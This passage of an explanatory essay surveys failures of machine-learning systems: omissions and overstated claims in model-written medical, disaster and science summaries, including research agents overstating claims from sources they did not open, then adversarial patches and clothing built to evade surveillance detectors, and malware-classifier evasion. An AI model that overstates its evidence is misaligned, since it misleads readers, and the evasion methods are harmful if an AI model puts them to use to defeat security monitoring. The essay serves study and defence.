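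Some summaries contain factual errors, whatever the scoring method. On one test day a person's systolic pressure was 177, and a model working from text wrote that "Blood pressure remained within normal limits." This is worse than leaving blood pressure out, because it gives the nurse a reason not to check. On another day the pressure peaked at 188 at 14:36 and was still 178 shortly before 18:00, but the summary gave a peak of 150 between 13:00 and 13:30. That summary would still count as a success under the recall measure, because it described the pressure as abnormally high.

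The rules behind this benchmark's answer key are a few lines of ordinary code, and by definition they find every event. An obvious design is therefore to have code find the events, the language model describe them, and code check that the description includes them all. The middle row of the table comes close to the first two steps, and its results show why the third is necessary. The rules don't identify which events matter most, though. They count a pressure of 141 as an event just as they do one of 177, and a nurse who gets a complete list of both will soon suffer from alarm fatigue.

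### Situation reports from five disasters

Aid agencies publish situation reports during a disaster to tell everyone involved how many people need what, and where. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compares 121 professional reports on five disasters with 261 that two DeepSeek models wrote from English-language tweets. With a language model's help, Kumar listed 15 kinds of information that professional reports contain, such as casualties, shelter, funding and blocked roads. Another model marked each item as present (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0) in a report, and the average was that report's completeness score.

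For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best group of machine reports scored 0.827 and the professional reports scored 0.821. A difference that small could easily be chance, and three other judge models scored the professional reports higher. The judges also read only the first 20,000 characters of each report. When Kumar had 12 long professional reports judged in full, their scores rose by 0.056 on average, about nine times the difference between the two groups. Still, by this measure the machine reports looked roughly as complete as the professional ones.

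The machine reports did much worse on numbers. In the three disasters with enough professional reports for a proper comparison, they reproduced only 5.4% to 11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day. For deaths, injuries and missing people, the range was higher, at 12.5% to 52.1%. A report can have a paragraph under every heading and still lack the figures an agency needs to decide how many tents to send.

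Most of the missing figures were never in the tweets. A program searched each day's tweets for the official numbers and found 14.3% to 19.6% of them, but many of those matches were coincidences because it counted any identical number as a match. Kumar checked 25 matches and 50 absences by hand and found that 4 of the matches and 45 of the absences were real. These checks suggest that the tweets contained roughly one official figure in nine. The models mostly didn't make numbers up. Between 85% and 90% of the figures in their reports matched a number in the tweets, and 24 of the 25 matches that Kumar checked were real.

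This failure differs from the one in the dementia study, where the reading of 177 was in the data. A better model could not have recovered a death toll that nobody had tweeted. A fuller feed might have contained more, since the models read at most 400 tweets a day from a collection that is itself a small sample. A summariser can still tell the reader that the toll is missing, but Kumar's measure does not encourage this, because its stricter version counts a heading followed by "no information" as absent. Anyone can post a tweet, so a hostile poster could also try to steer such a report, but Kumar did not test that.

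### Why the usual scores miss these errors

Developers often score a summary by its similarity to one that a person wrote. A common measure, ROUGE-L, counts the words that the two texts share in the same order. "Blood pressure remained within normal limits" and "Blood pressure rose above normal limits" share four of their six words, so they score 0.67 out of 1 even though they mean opposite things. Omissions can also have little effect on the score. Dropping a six-word sentence from a 300-word summary removes only 2% of the words, whether the sentence reported a dangerous blood pressure or a trivial detail.

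BERTScore, a newer measure, compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so synonyms count as similar. Kumar found that reports with higher BERTScores tended to be *less* complete in all three main disasters, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.47. Length explains part of this, since longer machine reports on Cyclone Idai tended to be more complete but have lower BERTScores. ROUGE-L had no reliable relationship with completeness.

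Many developers ask another language model to grade the summary instead. When Kumar asked a model to rate reports for usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility, its ratings rose with completeness in one disaster and fell in the other two, and none of these relationships was statistically reliable. A high clarity rating doesn't show that a summary is complete, since a summary can be clear about the wrong things. In the dementia study, GPT-4o-mini gave one small model's summaries 4 out of 5 for clarity both when they mentioned none of the abnormalities and when they mentioned a third of them. The chart-based summaries, which included the most events, got 2.71.

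A single overall grade also lets good style make up for missing content. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people rated summaries by five leading models and by human writers, scoring each quality separately. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence. Raters still ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, so style did not win overall in this study. Model judges broadly agreed with the people when they also scored each quality separately and could not grade their own work, so a model can evidently be a useful judge if it is asked a specific enough question.

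Event-based evaluation checks one fact at a time. The evaluator derives a list of required events from the source, then looks for each one in the summary and counts those that are missing. Checking each claim in the summary against the source also catches invented ones. The listed events need values and times, as the day with the peak of 188 shows, and the disaster reports show that a list of topics is not enough.

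The method's main weakness is that it can only catch omissions of things somebody thought to list. A rule for blood pressure above 140 is easy to write, but it is harder to write one for "more confused than last week", which might matter more for a person with dementia. Kumar acknowledges that his list has no separate entry for logistics or for protecting civilians, though agencies report on both.

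### Findings that lose their limits

A summary can mention every event and still misstate how certain they were. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this error in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broader than the original if it moved from the people in the study to people in general, from the past tense to the present, or from a description to a recommendation. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective".

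One of the original abstracts reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking other medicines. Llama 3.3's summary left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For full medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with summaries that experts wrote for a medical journal's digest. Claude models were the exception, and the breadth of their conclusions did not differ significantly from that of the original abstracts.

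When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. Peters and Chin-Yee tried only three prompts, and Rollwage, a commentator in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, thought a deeper analysis of prompts might have clarified the results.

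A stronger objection is that a broader conclusion can still be correct. Scientists often write in the present tense too, and 54% of the 200 original abstracts already contained the kind of conclusion the study counted. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the original text and did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claim. Fidelity to the text seems a fair standard, since a reader who asks for a summary wants to know what the researchers concluded. But the 73% figure therefore doesn't measure how many summaries would mislead a doctor.

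Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during a model's training prefer confident ones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models favoured decisiveness over expressing doubt. A summariser that sees only abstracts will also miss reservations that appear only in a paper's discussion section. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section, at least in some fields.

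All ten of those models are now old. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) tested current systems on a harder task, writing research reports from many documents. A judge model compared each main claim with the evidence in the documents the report cited. It rated at least 22% of claims from every system as materially overstated, with about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Sol, around half for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 90% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags. The task is too different from the 2025 one to show whether models have improved, but current systems clearly still overstate claims.

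One cause was that the systems opened few of the documents they cited (19% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 2% for Claude Sonnet 5) and relied on search results for the rest. Singha Roy and her colleagues then gave the two models the full documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both.

| What the model received | Overstated claims, Luna | Overstated claims, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
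| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

This time the instructions helped, but they worked best when the model had the full text in front of it.

### How clinical summaries compare with doctors' own

Doctors writing in a hurry also leave things out, so the fair test of a model's summary is to compare it with one of theirs. Stanford HAI's *AI can Outperform Humans in Writing Medical Summaries* (2024) describes an early study that favoured the models, and several later hospital studies have been encouraging.

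In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) compared two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays in New York, one by the patient's doctors and one by Epic's software. Junior doctors, who did not know which was which, had three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5% of the software's text and 44.8% of the doctors'. Senior physicians then rated the edited software versions as more complete, though slightly more prone to false details. This is a strong result for the software because the raters had spent ten minutes with each patient's record, so they could have spotted omissions. It is stronger still because the software ran on older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

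*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in the Netherlands in which clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries, one of each kind, without knowing which was which. Both kinds had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The AI-generated summaries were more concise, averaging 124 words against 204, but somewhat less complete. The raters found no hallucinations, but they did not have the patients' full records, so they could notice a false statement or an omission only if it made a summary look implausible or clash with the other one in the pair.

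The medians also don't show that twenty of the software's summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Of these, ten left out the course of the illness and nine left out the plan for further care. Both raters said they would trust 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the software's.

Smaller or simpler tests are consistent with this. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary-care records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the software's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, individual errors in summaries of 100 emergency visits had a low potential for harm on average. But according to Kahl and colleagues, 47% of those summaries left out something clinically relevant.

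These results are much better than the dementia benchmark's, partly because of the models and partly because the input was hospital notes. A doctor or nurse had already looked at the patient, decided what mattered and written it down, so most of the selection was done before the summariser ran. Nobody has done this for a day of raw sensor readings. Success with notes is therefore weak evidence that a model can monitor sensors, even if the finished summaries look the same.

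Small and colleagues have since worked with Epic to link the facts in each draft to the notes they came from. The links let a reader quickly check whether a statement is true, but they don't show which facts the draft left out. To find those, somebody still has to read the record or compare the draft with a list of what it should contain.

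## Surveillance cameras and overhead images

Security cameras record more video than guards can watch, and drones and satellites take more pictures than analysts can study, so software often screens the images first and people see only what it flags. An intruder, unlike a patient whose medical records are being summarised, has a reason to avoid being flagged, and he can choose his clothes with that in mind. Much of what researchers know about evasion comes from attacks on this kind of software.

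### How a detector scores an image

An object detector finds and names the objects in a picture. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector's output as a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software drops boxes that score below a threshold, usually around 0.5. If several remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score, so each person gets one box.

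*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how YOLOv2, an early version of the popular YOLO object detector, scores a picture. The model divides the picture into a grid of 32-by-32-pixel cells and predicts five boxes per cell, so a picture 416 pixels square gets 169 cells and 845 boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a score for every type of object, and an "objectness" score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. One box scoring above the detection threshold is enough to report a person, so an attacker who wants to go undetected has to push every box around him below it.

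### Following the gradient

The model computes each score by arithmetic on the pixel values. Calculus gives the rate at which the score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter, and the list of these rates for all the pixels is called the gradient. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the numbers inside the model, whereas an attacker adjusts the image and leaves the model unchanged.

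In the standard version of the problem, the change must be small. Let x be the image, y the right answer, f the model and δ the change. The attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The limit ε caps the change to any pixel so that the altered picture still looks like the original. Other versions limit the total size of the change instead. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, date the first report of such attacks on deep networks to 2014.

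A toy model shows how changes this small can matter. Suppose a detector takes a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A total above zero means "person". A photo of our intruder scores 1.5.

The attacker darkens each positively weighted pixel by 0.02 and brightens each negatively weighted pixel by the same amount. This is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which few people would notice. Each altered pixel lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so 10,000 of them lower it by 2, from 1.5 to −0.5, and the detector no longer reports a person.

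Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundred times less. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker. The spam filters had the same weakness because their scores were also sums, but a spammer had to add whole words, whereas someone altering a picture need only change thousands of values slightly.

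In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so attackers usually take many small steps. The projected-gradient method repeats this one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ]

L is the loss, a number that gets larger as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down, and α is the step size. The projection Π returns any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value to that limit. An older method takes a single step, which is quicker but weaker. On the toy model, one step of size ε already gives the worst possible result. On a network, the method is a good search but can miss a change that would have worked.

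### What a printed pattern must survive

An intruder can't normally edit the camera's pixels, so he has to change something in front of the lens, and faint changes are lost before they reach the image. Nguyen and colleagues list the obstacles: printers lose fine detail, the light changes, cameras differ, bodies bend and turn, and a site may have several cameras at different distances and angles. Physical attackers therefore mostly use a bold pattern, either on a limited area (an adversarial patch) or all over their clothing. Passers-by can see the pattern but take it for an ugly clothing design.

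The pattern also has to work in conditions its designer can't predict. Designers deal with this by optimising over many simulated conditions at once. If p is the pattern and T a random combination of size, angle, lighting and blur, they look for the p that minimises

the average, over many images x and many conditions T, of score(T(x with p)).

A pattern designed to work on many pictures is weaker on any one of them than a pattern made for that picture alone. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested both kinds on simulated overhead images, using a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. When each of 24 images had its own roof pattern, the model lost on average 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the pattern. With one pattern for all vehicles, it lost 6.5%. Pictures of vanishing objects are therefore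 weak evidence that an attack works generally, unless the same pattern also works on pictures its designer hadn't seen.

### Early tests on people and cars

Thys and colleagues tried to hide a person from the YOLOv2 detector using a piece of cardboard about 40 cm square. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians, pasted a patch over the middle of each person it found, and varied the patch's size, rotation, brightness and noise. They then adjusted the patch to reduce the highest objectness score in the picture, with penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

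On test photographs, the best patch reduced recall to 26%. A patch of random noise in the same place left it at 87%, so covering part of a person explains only a small part of the drop. One of the patches designed to reduce the score for "person" along with objectness came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. This approach was less effective, with a recall of 39%.

These figures come from patches pasted in digitally. Recall started at 100% by definition, because Thys and colleagues counted only people whom the detector had found without a patch. They also filmed a printed patch, which seemed to work well if the person held it in the right position, but they gave no success rate for it. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

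Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patterns. They trained a later YOLO version to find cars from above, then filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 m up and from a drone at 60 m. Some cars had a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the roof, and some stood between three long printed strips on the ground.

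In the street below the balcony, the roof sheets cut the cars' average objectness scores by 66% to 80%, and the strips cut them by 25% and 57%. In the car park under the drone, the roof sheets cut the three cars' scores by 25%, 49% and 79%.

The car park result is weaker than it looks, because in Du's digital tests there, a sheet of random colours already cut scores by 51% on average, and two of the three printed results were no better than that. The team did not print a random sheet for comparison. Adding snow, rain and fog to the optimisation made the patches less effective, even on test pictures with simulated weather.

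Du and colleagues presented their work as a warning about satellite images, but one of these roof sheets would be too small in such images to show much of a pattern. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 cm across, so a sheet would cover roughly four pixels by three.

### Tests on newer detectors

The 2019 patch performed poorly in a more recent digital test on YOLOv5. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that it hid people in 12.6% of images, about the same as random camouflage clothing with no optimisation (12.8%). Repeating the patch's pattern over the whole outfit raised its success to 62.1%, so much of its weakness came from the small area it covered.

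Most of the recent attacks use full outfits. Designers optimise the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a person so that it works from every side. The table gives the share of images in which a detector missed people wearing real outfits of this kind. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary and thermal cameras, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) covers only thermal cameras.

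| Study | Detector | Adversarial clothes | Ordinary clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | YOLOv11, ordinary camera | 61.2% | 9.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | YOLOv11, thermal camera | 64.4% | 11.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Three detectors combining both cameras | 73.5–79.2% | 15.2–19.6% |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples* | YOLOv9, thermal, indoors | 80.1% | 7.1% |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples* | YOLOv9, thermal, outdoors | 76.9% | 8.4% |

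Zhu's test is the more informative of the two because it covered a wider range of conditions. Five volunteers appeared in 116 videos, filmed indoors and outdoors, from all angles and at 2 to 15 m, which gave 5,220 pairs of images. The clothes' average success rate against the detector was 71.0%, compared with 99.6% in simulation. Even a careful simulation overstated how well the clothes worked, but 71% is still a serious failure rate for a detector.

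For the newest detectors, the evidence comes mostly from digital tests. Wang and colleagues attacked YOLOv13 and YOLO26 only in simulation. Real clothing bearing their pattern hid its wearer in over 90% of images at most viewing angles, but the paper does not name the detector used in that test. In simulation, the attack's success rate fell from 96% at 3 m to 61% at 9 m, and many security cameras are further away than that.

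A newer detector can be easier to fool than an older one. The attack in *VFACamou* (2026) succeeded in 56% of cases against YOLOv9, but in 40% against the much older YOLOv3.

All these figures are for single images, but a guard cares about whether somebody can cross the yard undetected. Zhu and colleagues took one image per second. If the results for each image were independent, a person whom the detector missed 71% of the time would have about a 3% chance of staying hidden for ten seconds. The actual chance is higher, because someone who is hidden usually faces the same way a second later, but it is probably well below 71%. An operator could take advantage of the repeated images by raising an alarm after a single detection, but that would also increase false alarms, much as scoring sepsis patients every 15 minutes does.

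Overhead, the recent evidence is much weaker. Shrestha and colleagues printed patterns that they had optimised in simulation, stuck them on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed the models from distances that matched heights of about 20 to 50 m. In 21 pairs of photos, with and without the pattern, the detector never lost the vehicle. Zero successes in 21 tries are still compatible with a true rate of up to 13.3%, and the rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the test could not show whether printing had weakened the attack. (The 21 pairs also came from only seven poses, which makes the real uncertainty larger.)

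Their simulations do more to weaken the case for overhead attacks. Against four detectors, the patterns succeeded 2.9% to 6.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% to 4.9% for plain objects of the same size. No pattern beat its plain counterpart by more than 2.6 percentage points. Without that comparison, a reader would have credited the patterns with failures that plain objects also cause.

Attackers may also have aims other than hiding. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) lists attacks that create ghost objects or make a tracking system confuse one person with another. These attacks could flood guards with false alarms or send them after the wrong person.

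### Flawed models or fragile patterns?

Researchers have two main explanations for why small changes to a picture can fool a network. One treats the weakness as a flaw in the model. A network has so many inputs, and is trained on so few of the possible pictures, that its output for pictures slightly different from the training examples is partly arbitrary. The toy detector fits this view, because nobody intended the weights of its 10,000 pixels to add up in an attacker's favour.

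The other explanation is that the model has learned patterns that do predict what is in a photograph. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain faint patterns of this kind, which people don't notice and which a small change to the image can reverse. Training a model only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using them.

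Their key experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. They altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary model classified it as the next category on the list, then labelled it with that category. To a person, every new label was wrong. A picture of a cat, for example, was labelled as a deer. They trained a fresh model on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

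The second model got 44% of the normal photographs right, where guessing gets 10% and a model with ordinary training gets about 95%. It should have learned nothing useful if the small changes were meaningless quirks of the first model, so the altered pictures must have contained patterns that really do go with the new labels. This would also explain why an attack on one model often works on another, since both have learned the same patterns from similar data.

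The result doesn't rule out the first explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed small changes that fooled a model, but a new model trained on the changed images learned nothing useful from them. Both kinds of weakness seem to exist, and it is hard to say how much each contributes to a printed shirt's success.

If the weakness is a flaw, better training might remove it without making the model less accurate. If the model relies on fragile but useful patterns, removing them will reduce its accuracy. The metal marker in the hospital X-rays was exposed as a shortcut when it stopped helping at a new hospital. Fragile patterns, however, keep working on new photographs until somebody attacks them, so ordinary testing can't find them.

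### Adversarial training

Adversarial training worked for Lowd and Meek's spam filters, and it is the most successful general defence for image models too. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two opposed parts:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

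In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the trainer picks the model's internal numbers θ to keep that worst loss small. In practice, the trainer runs the projected-gradient method on every batch of images and trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels. This takes several times as long as ordinary training because each training step includes a whole attack.

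Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still gets right when an attacker may change each one within a set limit. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, an ordinary model's robust accuracy is about zero. Madry's model had 46%, and 87% on unaltered pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised these figures to about 74% and 94% with much more computing power and artificially generated training images. This is substantial progress, but a model that misclassifies about a quarter of tiny pictures under attack is still not reliable enough to guard a building.

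Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A shirt alters some pixels completely and leaves others alone, which is very different from altering all of them by 3%. Zhu and colleagues tested eight defences against their clothing, including adversarial training, and the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time. *PBCAT* (2025) proposes a patch-based form of adversarial training for detectors.

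### What a certificate guarantees

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used in the test, and a better attack could lower it. A certified defence avoids this problem because it comes with a mathematical proof that no change to a given image within a stated limit can alter the answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. A small change to the image can shift the votes only so far. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning category gets at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the winner stays the same for every change of total size below

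R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and total size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The software has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a small, known chance of error.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. Turning a single black pixel white in one of its three colours is a change of size 1, which the certificate doesn't cover. If the attacker spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over a colour picture 224 pixels square, each value changes by less than half a brightness step. The proof is valid, but it only covers changes far smaller than those a person could make with a T-shirt.

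Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a model is right and provably stays right after any change up to a given size. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% for changes with a total size of up to 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reached 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof can fail even when no attack exists.

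Other certificates are designed for patches. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) moves a blank mask across the picture so that in at least one position it hides the whole patch. If the model classifies the clean picture correctly with masks at any two of these positions, the procedure will give the right answer whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is. On ImageNet, it certified 62% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture.

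The guarantee covers only patches up to the stated size. A mask big enough to cover a whole outfit would also cover most of the person, leaving the model little to recognise. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested an uncertified defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. It worked well against patches of the usual size, but its benefit disappeared when they made the patches 1.5 times as wide and optimised them against the defence.

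### More cameras and other sensors

A pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not affect a thermal one, which detects heat. Adding a second type of sensor therefore makes an attack harder, but it doesn't guarantee protection, since Zhu and colleagues made clothes that alter both images. The protection also depends on how the system combines its sensors.

In Zhu's digital tests, running a separate YOLOv11 detector for each camera was a good defence only against attackers who hadn't prepared for it. Clothes designed against detectors that merge the two images hid people from the separate detectors at most 1% of the time, but clothes designed against all the arrangements together hid them 96% of the time.

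Extra viewpoints also help. A flat patch has to face the camera, so a second camera to one side could defeat it. Full outfits work from all around, but Zhang and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested did better when the person stood side-on, probably because less of the pattern was visible. An operator who already has two cameras can improve detection cheaply by pointing them at the same doorway from different sides.

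### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many defences have looked much stronger than they were because the attack used to test them failed when other attacks could have succeeded. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the model. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the projected-gradient method can't use it to work out how to change the image. The tester records a failed attack, but a slightly larger change that pushes pixels over the rounding boundaries can still fool the model.

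Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference that year, all supposedly secure against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on hiding gradients in some way, and they broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. For steps like rounding, they ran the defence unchanged but estimated the gradient as if the step were smooth. For defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs. Madry's adversarial training, which did not depend on hidden gradients, withstood their attacks.

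They also listed signs that the attack used in a test is probably faulty: taking many small steps works less well than taking one, an attacker who knows the model does worse than one who doesn't, or an attacker who may change the picture without limit sometimes fails.

The same mistake can happen when a model has no defence. Shrestha and colleagues' first attack on one of their image models, which used a newer type of network, had a success rate of 0.5%, barely above the 0.3% for a plain sticker. The rate was low because the model was so confident about most vehicle pixels that the gradient there was close to zero, but a reader might have concluded that this type of network was immune. After the team changed how they calculated the loss and represented the pattern's colours, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

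A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attacker. Many researchers accepted this after 2018 but found such tests hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences, most of which had already undergone some sort of adaptive test.

Zhang and colleagues used real clothes to show how much difference an adaptive attacker makes. They filmed two actors turning in front of a camera and ran the video through Faster R-CNN with nine different defences. One outfit was designed against the undefended detector, and another against three versions together: undefended, with adversarial training, and with the defence that limits strong signals. The table shows how often each outfit hid its wearer.

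| Defence | Outfit designed against no defence | Outfit designed against three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| Limiting strong signals | 95% | 98% |
| Smoothing sharp edges in the image | 28% | 83% |
| Filtering out areas with unusually dense detail | 25% | 70% |

Anyone who tested only the first outfit would have reported that adversarial training almost solved the problem. The results in the last two rows are more worrying for defenders because the second outfit's designers had not optimised it against either of those defences.

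The detector is old, and its adversarial training used small pixel changes instead of clothes, so a newer system might do better. At first, the attacker also faced a trade-off between beating one defence and beating another. A third outfit, designed only against the adversarially trained detector, hid its wearer from that detector 77% of the time, but from the one that limits strong signals only 47% of the time. Designing against three versions at once largely removed the trade-off, but lowered the success rate against the adversarially trained detector by 12 percentage points.

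## Malware classifiers

Malware is software that does harm, for example by stealing passwords or encrypting a company's files for ransom. Antivirus programs traditionally look for signatures, which are distinctive traces of malicious files that somebody has already examined. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of new samples appear every day, too many to examine one by one. A classifier can generalise from old malware to files nobody has seen before, so many antivirus products now include one.

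Malware writers have a strong incentive to attack these classifiers, but their changes must leave the program working. A few wrong bytes can keep a program from starting, whereas wearing a patterned shirt to evade a detector doesn't stop a person from walking.

### Judging a program without running it

One way to check a suspicious file is to run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can do no damage, and watch what it does. This is slow, and Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that malware can check whether it is in a sandbox and do nothing harmful if it is. Static analysis examines the file without running it, which is fast enough to do for every download.

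A Windows program has a fixed layout. Headers specify how Windows should load the program, and a table gives the location of its main sections, which hold the code, images and other data (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026, *EXE-Bench*). The file may end with extra bytes, which Windows ignores when it loads the program.

Many classifiers first turn the file into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. EMBER, a widely used set of 2,381 features, records how often each byte value occurs, what the headers contain, statistics about the file's strings (runs of readable text), and which Windows functions the program uses. A calculator program that uses functions for reading other programs' memory, for example, would deserve a closer look.

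Other classifiers work on the raw bytes, or turn the file into a picture and apply image recognition. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 static classifiers on the same data and compared them. Those using hand-designed features performed best over time and under attack, while most of the deep networks did well only shortly after deployment.

They set the threshold at a false-positive rate of 1% where the model allowed it. On a computer with 5,000 harmless program files, that rate would produce about 50 false alarms, so antivirus companies are under pressure to make exceptions for popular software.

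### Changing the numbers and changing the file

An attack in feature space alters the feature vector, while an attack in problem space alters the actual file. The distinction matters a great deal for a program but hardly at all for a digital photograph, whose pixels are both the file and the classifier's input. Suppose the gradient shows that malware would pass if it used 12 Windows functions instead of 40. The attacker can easily write 12 into the vector, but the malware may need the other 28 functions to steal anything. There may not even be a program that produces the desired vector.

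*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses four conditions from earlier work for a realistic attack: the attacker can make the change in practice, the malware still works afterwards, the file looks plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change survives any clean-up the defender does before classifying the file.

The change doesn't have to be small, however. Gimenez and colleagues argue that the limits on pixel changes used in image research make little sense for malware, because victims never look at a program's bytes. An attacker can add megabytes of useless material but can remove very little without breaking the program. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) report in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that only 17 of the 2,381 EMBER-style features in one Windows dataset could change without damaging the file.

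To evade a malware classifier, an attacker needs a working variant of the malware that the classifier does not label malicious. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that there may be no such variant, so even an exhaustive search could fail.

Researchers have often overestimated how many of their modified files worked. For *DroidBreaker* (2026), Scano, Soi and colleagues ran original and modified Android apps on a real phone and compared which system functions they called. Earlier tests had mostly checked that a modified app could be installed or opened. After Scano's team fixed a fault in the code of one attack from 2020, all 100 apps it produced could be installed, but none of the 50 they ran kept its behaviour. After a second fix, 32 of 50 did. Another attack preserved behaviour in 8 of 50 apps, and a third in 28 of 50. The third attack's success rate against one classifier falls from 84% to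 about 48% if only working apps count.

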